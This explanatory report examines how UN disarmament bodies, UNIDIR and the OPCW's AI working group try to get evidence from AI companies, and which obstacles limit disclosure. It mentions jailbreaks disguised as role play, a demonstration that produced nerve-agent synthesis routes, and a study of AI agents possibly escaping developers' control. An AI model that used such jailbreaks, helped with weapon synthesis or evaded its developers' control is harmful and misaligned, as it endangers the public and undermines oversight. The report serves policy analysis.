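The date of Microsoft's submission is unreliable. The report gives it as 24 May 2024, but in the submission Microsoft welcomes a resolution that the General Assembly adopted seven months later. If the year should be 2025, the submission is dated six weeks after the deadline for the annex.

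### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

A year after the first resolution, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which set up three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

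The United States supported a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's new objection that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

The Assembly opened the exchanges to the "full participation" of industry, alongside states, international organisations, academics and civil society. Nakamitsu (2026), the head of UNODA, wrote to representatives of industry and other groups in April, quoting this promise and telling them where to find registration details. Companies could therefore attend in their own name, without joining a national delegation.

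UNODA's agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists 22 speakers, three of them from technology or defence companies. Arif Furkan Mendi, a director at the Turkish defence company HAVELSAN, was to speak on current trends. Michael Karimian, Microsoft's director of digital diplomacy, was on the panel about how developers design, build and test military AI. Rahul Singh, co-founder and vice-president for engineering of the Indian drone maker ideaForge, was on the panel about buying, operating and retiring it.

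The list includes nobody from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or any other frontier laboratory, but it covers only the people chosen to introduce the sessions, and other participants could speak from the floor. The gap was most noticeable in the session on how AI combines with other technologies, where the two listed speakers came from SIPRI and the ICT4Peace Foundation. One question for that session was how civilian AI models might affect cybersecurity, and frontier developers test for such effects before release.

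### What the organisers asked industry to present

The panel with Karimian had the best chance of producing evidence. Its guiding questions included some on current procedures for testing military AI and their limits. However, the agenda invited delegations to share their testing practices and contained only a broad question about the private sector's role. The panel also had just 90 minutes to cover five stages of development, the last of which was testing.

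The agenda specifically invited companies to contribute only once, in an hour-long session on the final morning that they shared with UN agencies, the Red Cross, academics and civil society. It invited them to "showcase applied use cases" in which AI strengthens international peace and security, and suggested tools for cybersecurity and for supporting the law of war as examples.

An invitation like this encourages companies to describe their successes. A company whose targeting aid had failed in the field would have had no obvious place to report the failure and little reason to do so. An organiser who wanted evidence could have asked each firm for the error rate of one product already in service and the conditions under which the firm measured it.

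### Who came, and what they left on record

Published accounts of the exchanges mostly describe what states argued about. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) write that the United States, Israel and most of the big technology companies in the sector did not actively participate. The three work for ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, which campaign on free expression and privacy. They complain that delegates discussed states' legal duties at length but paid little attention to companies, even though companies supply the cloud services, models and maintenance that military AI depends on.

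Industry's role received more attention outside the formal sessions. The 16 June programme included a lunchtime event on the subject, the United Nations' *Private Actors, Public Stakes* (2026). Privacy International and the Dutch peace organisation PAX held a side event on the military's ties with large technology firms, but Joris and colleagues say its message did not reach the official debate.

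Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that government and academic experts explained how armed forces now use AI. One example in the article is the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. The American officers who use Maven and the engineers at Palantir, which supplies it, are best placed to know how often it makes mistakes, but the United States did not attend the UN meeting and Palantir was not on the list of speakers.

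Because the United States was absent, criticism of it also went unanswered. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), China accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. An American official could have described what Washington requires of developers, and delegates could then have checked that description against American law.

The resolution did not prevent American companies from attending the meeting, although the US government did not attend. Karimian, from the American company Microsoft, was on the agenda. A firm that sells to the US government may still hesitate to speak at a meeting that the government has rejected.

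None of these accounts mentions a company presenting test results or incident records. Judging by the agenda topics, the three company talks were general briefings. The engineers from HAVELSAN and ideaForge may have been more specific, but the format makes this hard to establish. *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an analyst in Singapore's defence ministry, explains that formal UN debates leave recordings and transcripts online, while informal consultations are typically not televised. The organisers had to produce only one document, a "factual summary".

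The informality was partly deliberate. When states negotiated the resolution, one delegation wanted the exchanges to have no official status, and others wanted assurance that nothing said there would commit them later. These conditions make it easier for cautious governments to attend, but a delegate who missed Singh's talk might have no transcript to check for a number.

The same article urges states to send defence officials as well as diplomats and lawyers, because defence officials run the policies and use the systems. Their presence would also help with evidence, because officials whose army tested a product before accepting it may know the results even if the supplier's representative will not discuss them.

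### The next UN meetings

States meeting in Geneva broadly agreed to keep discussing military AI but did not agree on what to do about it. Just Security reports that most of them wanted a permanent UN process, and that many saw an open-ended working group, which any member state can join, as the obvious choice.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution that provides for structured dialogues in 2027 and 2028. South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored it, as they had the earlier ones, and this was their third success in a row (Korean Culture and Information Service, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*).

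The dialogues will give UNODA more time with companies than a single three-day meeting did. How much evidence they yield will depend on the agenda. Inviting companies to showcase useful applications again would probably bring more demonstrations, but asking for test methods or failure reports would at least show which companies are willing to provide them.

Companies will also be able to speak at the next REAIM summit, which Kenya plans to host in Nairobi in April 2027. According to Just Security, one strength of the summits is that they can bring in the private sector, and the United States has not rejected them as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. American developers may therefore find it easier to speak in Nairobi than at a meeting that the General Assembly has set up.

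Small delegations already struggle to keep up with the UN's working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and small companies would too. If companies spread their contributions over several forums, a delegate will have to search all of them to find out what one company has said, and may miss contradictions between its statements.

### Company access to the autonomous weapons talks

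Companies can also attend the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Only the Convention's parties take decisions, but Just Security notes that all states and non-governmental actors may attend. A government can also put a company's engineer on its delegation. The engineer then speaks for the state, and the other delegates may never learn which company's experience informed the statement.

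The group disagrees over whether selecting a target already includes identifying it. A supplier could use design documents for a real system to show whether its software does this in one step or two. If it brought only a position on the proposed treaty, it would just add to the opinions delegates have already heard.

Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres urged the Convention's review conference in November to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The conference extended the group's work through 2028 without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

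For companies, this means two more years of meetings that they may attend and none that they must.

### UNIDIR's work with companies

UNIDIR deals with companies more directly. In March 2024 it started the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) with Microsoft, which was already helping to fund UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme that year (Afina, 2024, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*). RAISE brings companies together with states, international organisations, academics and civil society.

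People from these groups also meet in public. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* records a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR moderated, and the speakers were Karimian, a Red Cross expert, a Chinese researcher who works on AI and satellite imagery, and an Indonesian naval commander. A mixed panel like this lets an officer or a humanitarian lawyer challenge a company's account immediately.

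Karimian has represented Microsoft in RAISE, at that session and on the Geneva agenda. A director of digital diplomacy can explain a company's policies well, but the engineers who ran a test would normally have to answer detailed questions about how a model performed in it.

Microsoft's submission to the Secretary-General describes the RAISE roundtable as a place for dialogue and governance proposals. These are useful, but they count as briefing and opinion. The contacts made there may be more valuable, because UNIDIR can later make more precise requests of people it already knows.

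In February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a draft Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour. That month, Afina also treated "structured engagement with industry" as a separate topic in the conclusions of UNIDIR's report on its regional consultations. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, argues that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable, predictable and able to operate within international law.

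Geiss told reporters in October that the framework would offer "practical, voluntary guidelines", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR planned consultations that week with defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors, among others. Subcontractors and investors could be unusually good sources, because a firm that labels training images knows how many labels are wrong, and an investor may have asked to see a start-up's test results before investing.

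Guidelines on behaviour do not by themselves produce evidence, because a company can test its products as a guideline recommends and tell nobody what it found. The framework would help disarmament bodies more if companies that joined it also promised to share information, for example by publishing their test methods or notifying UNIDIR of serious failures.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer some basis for such a promise. Under these principles, Joris and colleagues explain, companies should identify, prevent, mitigate and account for the harm their business does to human rights, and this includes suppliers of military AI. But neither the principles nor UNIDIR's framework is legally binding, so any reporting would still depend on each company's goodwill.

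### The Centre of Excellence and its forum

UNIDIR launched a permanent Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the last day of the Geneva exchanges. It combines research, dialogue and training for states. The next day UNIDIR opened a two-day conference on AI, security and ethics, so company representatives in Geneva for the exchanges could stay for it.

According to ABC News, Geiss said that the Centre has received money from all five major nuclear powers: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. The United States therefore helped fund the Centre, although it boycotted the exchanges, which ended the day the Centre opened. American companies may feel freer to speak at a research centre that their government helps fund than in a process that it voted against.

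In October UNIDIR announced that the Centre would open a forum on military AI for "actors from every relevant sector". Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, so it is too early to say whether companies will share data there or only send speakers.

UNIDIR announced a separate project on how armed groups misuse AI, where the case for company evidence is easier to make. Geiss says these groups already use AI to plan and carry out operations. A developer that runs its own models can see some of these attempts in its misuse records. It could tell UNIDIR how many cases it has found, how it found them and what kinds of help the groups wanted, without publishing the conversations. UNIDIR would then have a company-reported result, one step above anything in Microsoft's submission.

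### What the Chatham House rule gains and loses

To encourage candour, experts often meet under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. Suppose an engineer tells such a meeting that the company's drone software mistakes tractors for military vehicles when there is snow on the ground. In a public session, this admission might lose the company a contract or help someone sue it. Under the rule, the company takes less risk, and the delegates hear about a failure that it would leave out of a sales presentation. An engineer from a rival firm might even say that their software has the same problem.

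However, the delegates can report only that a supplier has a problem with snow. Colleagues who were not in the room do not know whom to ask about the size of the test or the version of the software. They also cannot tell whether the speaker was describing their own company's product or a competitor's, so they cannot allow for the speaker's interests. If the same engineer tells the story at two meetings, two delegations may believe they have independent sources. If the company later advertises its software as reliable in all weather, nobody who heard the admission is allowed to point out the contradiction publicly.

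A claim like this ranks below a company-reported result, even if it includes a precise error rate, because no named company has vouched for the figure.

The rule also protects speakers less than people tend to assume. It conceals who spoke but not what they said, so revealing a trade secret is still unsafe and revealing a classified test is still unlawful. In a field with few suppliers, the details alone may identify the company. A careful engineer will therefore leave out the product, the place and the numbers, which a reader would need to check the account.

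SIPRI held a closed dialogue in September 2026. In earlier meetings with companies and others, it learned that many small and medium-sized firms seldom prioritise dual-use risks. The finding is believable because firms gain little by admitting this. It does not show how many firms have never tested their products, or what those products can do.

Delegates can get more from a closed meeting if they treat what they hear as a lead. A delegate who learns privately that snow causes errors can ask every drone supplier, on the record, for its winter test results. The request need not reveal who mentioned the problem, and each supplier that replies must put its name to the answer.

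## How do the chemical and biological weapons treaties learn from AI developers?

Of all disarmament bodies, the OPCW has the fullest public record of trying to learn from AI developers. Between April 2024 and March 2026, it convened an expert meeting, co-hosted a conference, ran a Temporary Working Group (TWG) on AI for a year and published the group's report. Companies gave the TWG overviews, demonstrations and some figures about their own products, but the record doesn't show any frontier developer sharing unpublished results from its safety tests. The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation that could run a similar exercise.

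### From an expert meeting to a working group

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Director-General, had followed AI for years before the organisation began to consult widely. On 22 and 23 April 2024, the Director-General brought together ten outside experts, two of them members of the Board. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the Board's temporary working group, the aim was to learn what AI could already do in chemistry and what it might do soon.

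In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a much larger conference in Rabat. Its 190 participants came from governments, international and non-governmental organisations, universities and the chemical industry, and represented 46 of the treaty's 193 states parties. The OPCW did not mention AI developers in its description of the participants. A chemical manufacturer that uses AI can explain how well a tool works in its own plant, but does not know what other customers ask the tool for.

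The Director-General had already announced the TWG in July 2024. The Board's terms of reference allowed him to set it up without a vote of member states. The group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025.

The TWG had to review six technical areas, from planning chemical syntheses to training inspectors. It also had to consider which red flags might reveal misuse of AI and which existing safeguards the OPCW could build on. Its instructions did not include collecting developers' test results. Like the General Assembly's request for views on military AI, the instructions were broad enough to invite general answers.

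### Who sat on the group and who spoke to it

The TWG had 15 members from 14 states parties. Three worked for companies: the chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, at the consultancy Accenture; Michael Kuiper at Google DeepMind; and Arthur Li at Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical syntheses. Another member, Molly Strausbaugh, came from CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that compiles chemical data. Most of the others were academics.

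The full group met in The Hague in April 2025, in Shanghai in June and in the Netherlands again in September, with regular online meetings in between. It heard 26 presentations: ten from its own members, three from OPCW staff and 13 from invited experts. The report names 14 invited speakers, one of whom shared a talk with a member. Six of the 14 worked for companies: Google DeepMind, IBM, NVIDIA, Chemical.AI, molecule.one and On Demand Pharmaceuticals.

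Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not on either list, and the report does not say whether the organisers invited them. Neither list includes anyone from a national AI institute, although the report mentions the UK AI Security Institute's research. An institute that tests several developers' models could have compared them in a single talk.

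According to an annex, the group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 over several months to help combine members' contributions into draft text, while experts reviewed the results and made the final decisions. Members could learn from this how well Claude drafts a report, but not what Anthropic had found when it tested Claude's knowledge of chemical weapons.

The OPCW published a summary of each main meeting that names the speakers and their employers, which the Chatham House rule would have prohibited. Outsiders can therefore hold a company to what its speaker said and ask it for more detail. Most questions from members appear in the summaries without names.

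### What the company speakers presented

In April, Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind gave the talk most relevant to frontier models. She described "thinking models", which reason through a problem in steps before answering. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), she reported that these models now beat experts on well-known public tests, that meaningful improvements arrived within weeks, and that progress was particularly strong in biology.

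Iljazi then described how her team handles dangerous abilities. It studies how people might misuse a model, tests the model against limits identified beforehand, and adds protections such as filtering the training data. On chemical weapons, she presented questions for defining risk factors and identifying capability thresholds. The summary contains no answers to these questions, no score on a chemical test, no threshold, and no statement about whether a Google model had come close to one.

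In the discussion, members asked about models that help people make or obtain chemical weapons. They heard examples of jailbreaks disguised as role play or creative writing, and they discussed whether current evaluations could keep up with new threats. Iljazi and others said that recent models resisted such prompts better but that gaps remained. Having a developer acknowledge these gaps on the record is useful, but a failure rate would have shown how large they were.

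The other talks from large technology companies were also general briefings. Teodoro Laino of IBM described AI models that design molecules, plan syntheses and program laboratory robots, and much of this work was already published. In Shanghai, Simon See of NVIDIA explained the mathematics behind scientific AI, and Kuiper surveyed the available chatbots and gave advice on using them.

Laino also suggested that AI developers adopt coordinated disclosure, as in cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. A similar system for chemistry could give the OPCW early notice of a dangerous ability if the rules listed the OPCW among those to be notified.

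Smaller companies offered more figures. Stanisław Jastrzębski of molecule.one, a Polish firm, estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of chemical reactions fail. If each step had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, a five-step synthesis would work at the first attempt about one time in six. Jastrzębski argued that automated chemistry needs better planning software more than better robots. The company sells planning software, so it has an interest in this view, but the failure rate is useful for judging how soon machines could make a complex chemical unaided.

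Luke Rogers spoke in September for On Demand Pharmaceuticals, a US firm that makes medicines close to the patients who need them. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) records that a six-month pilot project had delivered about 12,000 doses of seven drugs. The company's software can guide even non-experts through a synthesis step by step. Members raised the dual-use potential of such guidance, and the summary notes that designing the process still takes expertise.

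The firm may well know how often non-experts make mistakes with and without the software. Comparing those two error rates would come close to measuring uplift, but the summary does not include them.

### A demonstration and a student's experiment

Chemical.AI came closest to presenting a misuse test. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), Ning Xia showed in Shanghai that the company's software could produce ten synthesis routes for the nerve agents sarin and VX, along with 30 similar molecules, in 30 seconds. The claim is more believable because it reflects badly on the company's own product, although the demonstration also advertised the software's speed.

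Its importance for weapons control is harder to judge because the summary does not record how many of the ten routes were new, whether anyone had checked that they would work, or whether the software gives the same answers to ordinary customers. At the same meeting, the TWG's subgroup on synthesis concluded that the publicly available tools it had reviewed typically lead users to routes already in the scientific literature, and that judging whether a new route is feasible still requires deep human expertise. Software that produces ten routes in 30 seconds could therefore save an expert some reading but be of little use to a novice.

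Mariella Steinöcker, a student at the Vienna University of Technology, provided the most thoroughly tested evidence about companies' products. Her master's thesis, written in cooperation with the Austrian Armed Forces, examined whether non-state groups could make chemical weapons with AI and a simple laboratory. She asked six planning tools, including IBM's and Chemical.AI's, how to make two precursors (starting materials) of chemicals that the treaty had recently listed.

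The tools proposed 34 routes. Steinöcker assessed their feasibility, safety, cost and required skills, then chose two routes for each precursor and tried them in the laboratory. Some reactions gave the intended product. Others failed because the results were hard to reproduce, the technical standards were low or the AI's suggestion was wrong. Several routes appeared to need only basic laboratory skills.

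Four routes are too few to give a reliable success rate, and making a precursor is not the same as making a weapon. The experiment is still stronger evidence than any of the company talks, because someone outside the companies chose the task, carried it out and analysed the products. It also shows that the OPCW can learn about software on the market without waiting for the vendor. However, such a test cannot show what a vendor's other customers have asked, or how a frontier model behaves without its safeguards.

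The summaries condense each talk to about a page, so they may omit results that speakers presented. The TWG did not rely on any such results in its final report.

### What evidence the final report uses

The OPCW report has more than 140 footnotes, many of them to scientific papers. None cites a developer's internal evaluations or the safety documents that frontier developers publish with their models, although some companies had already made results public when the report was written.

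A well-known example of misuse is a 2022 study in which Fabio Urbina and three colleagues changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model. The model then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The study shows that a tool for finding safe drugs can also search for poisons. However, it predates ChatGPT, and making and testing a predicted poison would take much more work.

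The report covers general-purpose models mainly by describing the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. One of the Forum's central concerns is that such models may make chemical weapons easier to design. The report gives no measurement of how much easier they have made it.

The TWG had to rely on its members' judgement instead. In April, the synthesis subgroup considered software for planning syntheses reliable and the problem largely solved, but thought remote laboratories too unreliable to make chemicals. By September it had noted rapid progress in automated laboratories, but still thought that handling toxic chemicals took so much human skill that the immediate risk of misuse was limited. Readers cannot check these expert opinions as they could check test results.

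Half of the report's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example in processing states' declarations, training inspectors and identifying unknown chemicals. One of these, Recommendation 10, is that the OPCW hire data scientists and software engineers. They would also help it assess evidence from companies, because they could spot a badly designed test or a missing comparison.

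### What the report recommends about developers

Four recommendations concern companies that build AI tools for chemistry. They appear in the chapter by the synthesis subgroup, which Kuiper of Google DeepMind led at the first two meetings. The whole TWG agreed on them by consensus. They focus more on specialised software and automated laboratories than on chatbots. That focus does not necessarily reflect Kuiper's influence, because the terms of reference asked about synthesis tools and automated production and did not mention general-purpose models.

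Recommendation 2 is that the OPCW should formally monitor automated laboratories and build up its own ability to assess them. One type is the cloud laboratory, where customers send instructions over the internet to machines at the provider's site. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment. RAND, an American research organisation, counted 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories, according to the report.

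Cloud laboratories matter to the OPCW because its checks depend on what states declare about chemicals and plants. A customer who designs a molecule with AI and orders it from a cloud laboratory may never handle the ingredients or buy any equipment. Purchase records would then cover only part of what happened, while the laboratory would have the customer's full instructions.

The TWG wants the OPCW to engage systematically with leading developers, carry out regular technical assessments and run exercises based on real uses. The exercises are the most likely to produce evidence. For example, with a provider's consent, OPCW staff could place a harmless order that resembles a suspicious one and see whether anybody questions it. They could then compare the result with the provider's description of its safeguards.

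Under Recommendation 4, the Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, would keep an up-to-date list of vendors that sell or give away AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. Staff could record what each tool does, how people get access to it and which safeguards it has. They could find much of this on public websites, but they would need the vendor's help to learn how often a filter misses a dangerous request.

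The OPCW would also use the list to decide which vendors to approach about the risks. The report describes measures vendors could take: verifying users, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and running "red-flag" tests for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. These tests would produce the kind of data that the TWG lacked, but sharing the results is not part of the recommendation.

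Recommendation 5 calls for partnerships with AI and chemistry communities, publishers and scientific journals. It mentions dialogue, but its stated benefit is that AI developers would learn about the Chemical Weapons Convention and the OPCW's work. This could still lead to better evidence, because a developer that has never heard of the treaty's lists of chemicals is unlikely to test whether its model helps people make them. The OPCW would also have someone at the company to ask.

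At the September meeting, the subgroup on data prediction discussed going further by engaging generative AI developers to watch for misuse, such as attempts to generate chemicals on the treaty's lists, in line with the work of national AI institutes. The final recommendations do not include this proposal. The report notes that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggests that the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

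### Signs of misuse that a vendor sees first

Recommendation 6 is that the OPCW list signs that someone is misusing AI, whether deliberately or through ignorance, so that authorities in member states can recognise misuse. The report suggests four possible signs. The table shows who is most likely to notice each sign and what information would make it usable.

| Possible sign | Who is likely to notice first | What would make it usable |
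|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains or makes a listed or toxic chemical, or a new variant, without a legitimate reason | Chemical suppliers, customs officers, inspectors | Trade and inspection records |
| Unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform | The vendor | Data on normal queries |
| Sensitive queries through an anonymised connection to the software | The vendor | The share of honest customers who also hide their identity |
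| Rapid prototyping of new precursors or intermediates | The vendor during design, a laboratory or supplier during production | Data on how quickly ordinary research projects move |

A government may already have the powers it needs to look for the first sign. It cannot normally see what people type into a private company's software, so it can use the second and third signs only if the vendor looks for them and reports what it finds. The report observes that signs of misuse may increasingly appear in digital interactions, but it does not say how the authorities would get access to them.

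Some governments would struggle to act even on a clear warning. According to the OPCW summary, Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, told the TWG in April 2025 that almost a third of states parties had not yet passed national laws to enforce their treaty obligations. Without such a law, an authority may have no power to demand a vendor's records.

Writing the list also requires company data, because nobody can define an unusual query without knowing what is usual. For example, a pesticide chemist may have good reason to ask about molecules that resemble nerve agents. A university may send all its traffic through one shared connection, which could look like an attempt to hide who is asking.

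A sign's usefulness depends partly on how often it flags innocent users. Suppose that ten of a platform's 100,000 users want to make a weapon, and that a proposed sign flags eight of them but also one in every hundred of the other users. The vendor would have about 1,008 suspects, more than 99 per cent of them innocent. If the sign flagged only one in every 10,000 innocent users, there would be about 18 suspects, few enough to investigate individually.

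Experts in a meeting cannot tell which of these two cases applies. A vendor could find out by applying the proposed sign to past queries, counting the accounts that match and reviewing a sample of them. The vendor could then give the OPCW the totals without disclosing any customer's chemistry. The result would be company-reported, and it would be stronger if several vendors tested the same sign.

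The TWG suggests holding workshops with experts from states parties to develop the list, and consulting technical experts to keep it current. It does not say that vendors should attend or bring data. Without vendors and their data, the workshops could produce a sensible description of suspicious behaviour, but could not estimate how often innocent chemists would match it.

According to the report, people can install some synthesis tools on their own computers. The vendor then doesn't see their queries, as with open-weight models, so authorities would have to rely mainly on physical signs such as purchases and laboratory work.

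### What has happened since, and the proposed AI unit

The TWG's mandate ended before its report came out in March 2026. Under its terms of reference, the Scientific Advisory Board and the Director-General were to review the work and decide whether the group should continue. The Board was scheduled to meet in May, and a workshop in Seoul followed in June. The recommendations are advisory, so the OPCW can choose which to carry out, and each company can choose whether to cooperate.

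Some members had wanted a more lasting arrangement. In April 2025, the subgroup on data prediction discussed a permanent AI unit within the Scientific Advisory Board. In June, according to the OPCW summary of the Shanghai meeting, it proposed the unit again, along with systems for monitoring dual-use AI. The 16 final recommendations do not include the unit. Recommendation 1 offers lighter options: periodic assessments by staff, expert meetings, Board focus groups, or a combination of these.

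The choice between a permanent unit and occasional expert meetings affects how much the OPCW can learn from companies. The final report came eleven months after Iljazi's talk, in which she had described meaningful advances in the field within weeks. A permanent unit could ask the same developers the same questions whenever they released a new model, and it would notice if an answer changed or a company stopped replying. Occasional meetings could do this too, but only if staff kept the earlier answers and the organisers invited the same companies back.

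The OPCW can also generate some evidence itself. Recommendation 14 is to use AI tools to look for new routes to known chemical weapons, particularly routes that start from uncontrolled chemicals. According to the report, the organisation's AI Research Challenge, which covers predicting chemical properties and using AI in chemical forensics, should also produce useful data. This work would give OPCW staff first-hand experience of what the tools can do, which they could use to question vendors' claims.

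### The Biological Weapons Convention

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could not have copied this process because they have no director-general to appoint a working group and no standing scientific board to receive its report. Attempts to negotiate a verification protocol, which would have created an organisation for the treaty, failed in 2001. The Convention's small Implementation Support Unit, part of UNODA, organises meetings and helps member states but is not a scientific assessment body.

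AI developers therefore need an invitation to attend the Convention's meetings. A government can include a company's scientist in its delegation, as at the autonomous weapons talks. A state, research institute or charity can also ask a developer to speak at a side event, but the talk might not leave an official record like the OPCW's summaries.

This is a particular problem because companies already hold evidence the parties could use, such as Anthropic's records of the scientists it blocked. Even Iljazi's remark about rapid progress in biology went to a group that advises on chemical weapons.

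A working group that the parties set up in 2022 to strengthen the Convention has been negotiating the proposed science and technology mechanism. A leading option has been a hybrid, with a broad forum open to experts from all member states and a smaller committee to prepare reports. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block the plan.

In the hybrid's broad forum, every state could hear the same briefing and question the developer, but a company would be unlikely to share the details of a dangerous test there. The smaller committee could examine sensitive results more closely if the parties gave it rules for protecting secrets, but states without a member on the committee would have to trust its conclusions.

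The mechanism could also improve on the TWG by asking for specific information. Its organisers could invite every frontier developer to state which biological tests it ran on its newest model, which version it tested and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the work. The parties would learn more from even a short answer than from another overview of how AI models work. The organisers could also publish the list of companies that replied, so that any refusal would be on record.

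The two treaties could share some of this work. According to SIPRI research that the TWG cites, cloud laboratories create both chemical and biological proliferation risks, and the TWG took its idea of red-flag tests from a study of biological AI models. A provider that offers both kinds of experiment could describe its customer checks once, in a form usable under both treaties. At present, only the OPCW has staff who could request that description and keep it on file.

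## What keeps companies from sharing what they know?

Five obstacles keep AI companies from giving disarmament bodies more evidence: trade secrets, information hazards, military secrecy, legal exposure and pressure from their own governments. Companies can often decide on their own to disclose trade secrets, but others have a say in whether most of the other obstacles can be lifted.

A disarmament body can offer a reluctant company three compromises. Summary disclosure gives only the conclusion or the totals. Delayed disclosure comes after the details have lost their value. Restricted disclosure gives everything to a few people who promise to keep it secret. The table shows which compromise suits each obstacle.

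| Obstacle | Who can refuse | Information at stake | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The company | Training methods, efficiency figures, forecasts | Restricted disclosure, or a summary that an outsider has checked |
| Information hazards | The developer, or a government that classifies the result | Details that would help someone make a weapon or mount an attack | A summary for all states, with details for very few people |
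| Military secrecy | The armed force that buys the system | Performance limits, uses, locations | A summary of how the supplier tested the system, with the customer's approval |
| Legal exposure | The company on its lawyers' advice, sometimes a licensing authority | Controlled technology, users' data, business plans, news that moves share prices | Depends on the law |
| Government pressure | The company's own government | The government's policy and its control over suppliers | None of the three reliably |

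### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. An owner who does not take reasonable steps to keep it confidential risks losing legal protection, so a company has reason to withhold trade secrets even from people it trusts if they cannot promise secrecy.

In 2026 Anthropic gave an outsider unusually wide access to such secrets. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

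METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80 per cent.

Readers can check only part of the case for this. METR published an estimate that an index of test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

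Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose any removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore has an outside expert's judgement and a rough description of the evidence behind it. That is better than the company's word alone, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

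Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions matter less for weapons than they might seem to, because a disarmament body rarely needs to know how to train a model efficiently. If a developer reports how many volunteers grew a virus with its model's help, a rival learns little about building the model. The trade secrets are more likely to be in how the developer filtered its training data or designed its safeguards, and it could leave those out without hiding the result.

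An earlier METR project supports this view. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might slip out of the companies' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. The companies seem to have found it easier to be open about this risk than Anthropic later did about the speed of its research.

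Summaries protect trade secrets well, but how informative they are depends on who writes them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

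The difference affected a safety judgement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Only a reader with both versions could have seen how much uncertainty the public version left out.

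A workable compromise for disarmament bodies may be for the company to publish a summary and for an outsider who has seen the full version to confirm that the summary is fair. METR has done this more than once. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version omits.

An outside organization that receives a company's confidential information needs strict rules for handling it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A disarmament body that normally sends its papers to every member would need similar rules before a company could safely share such information with it.

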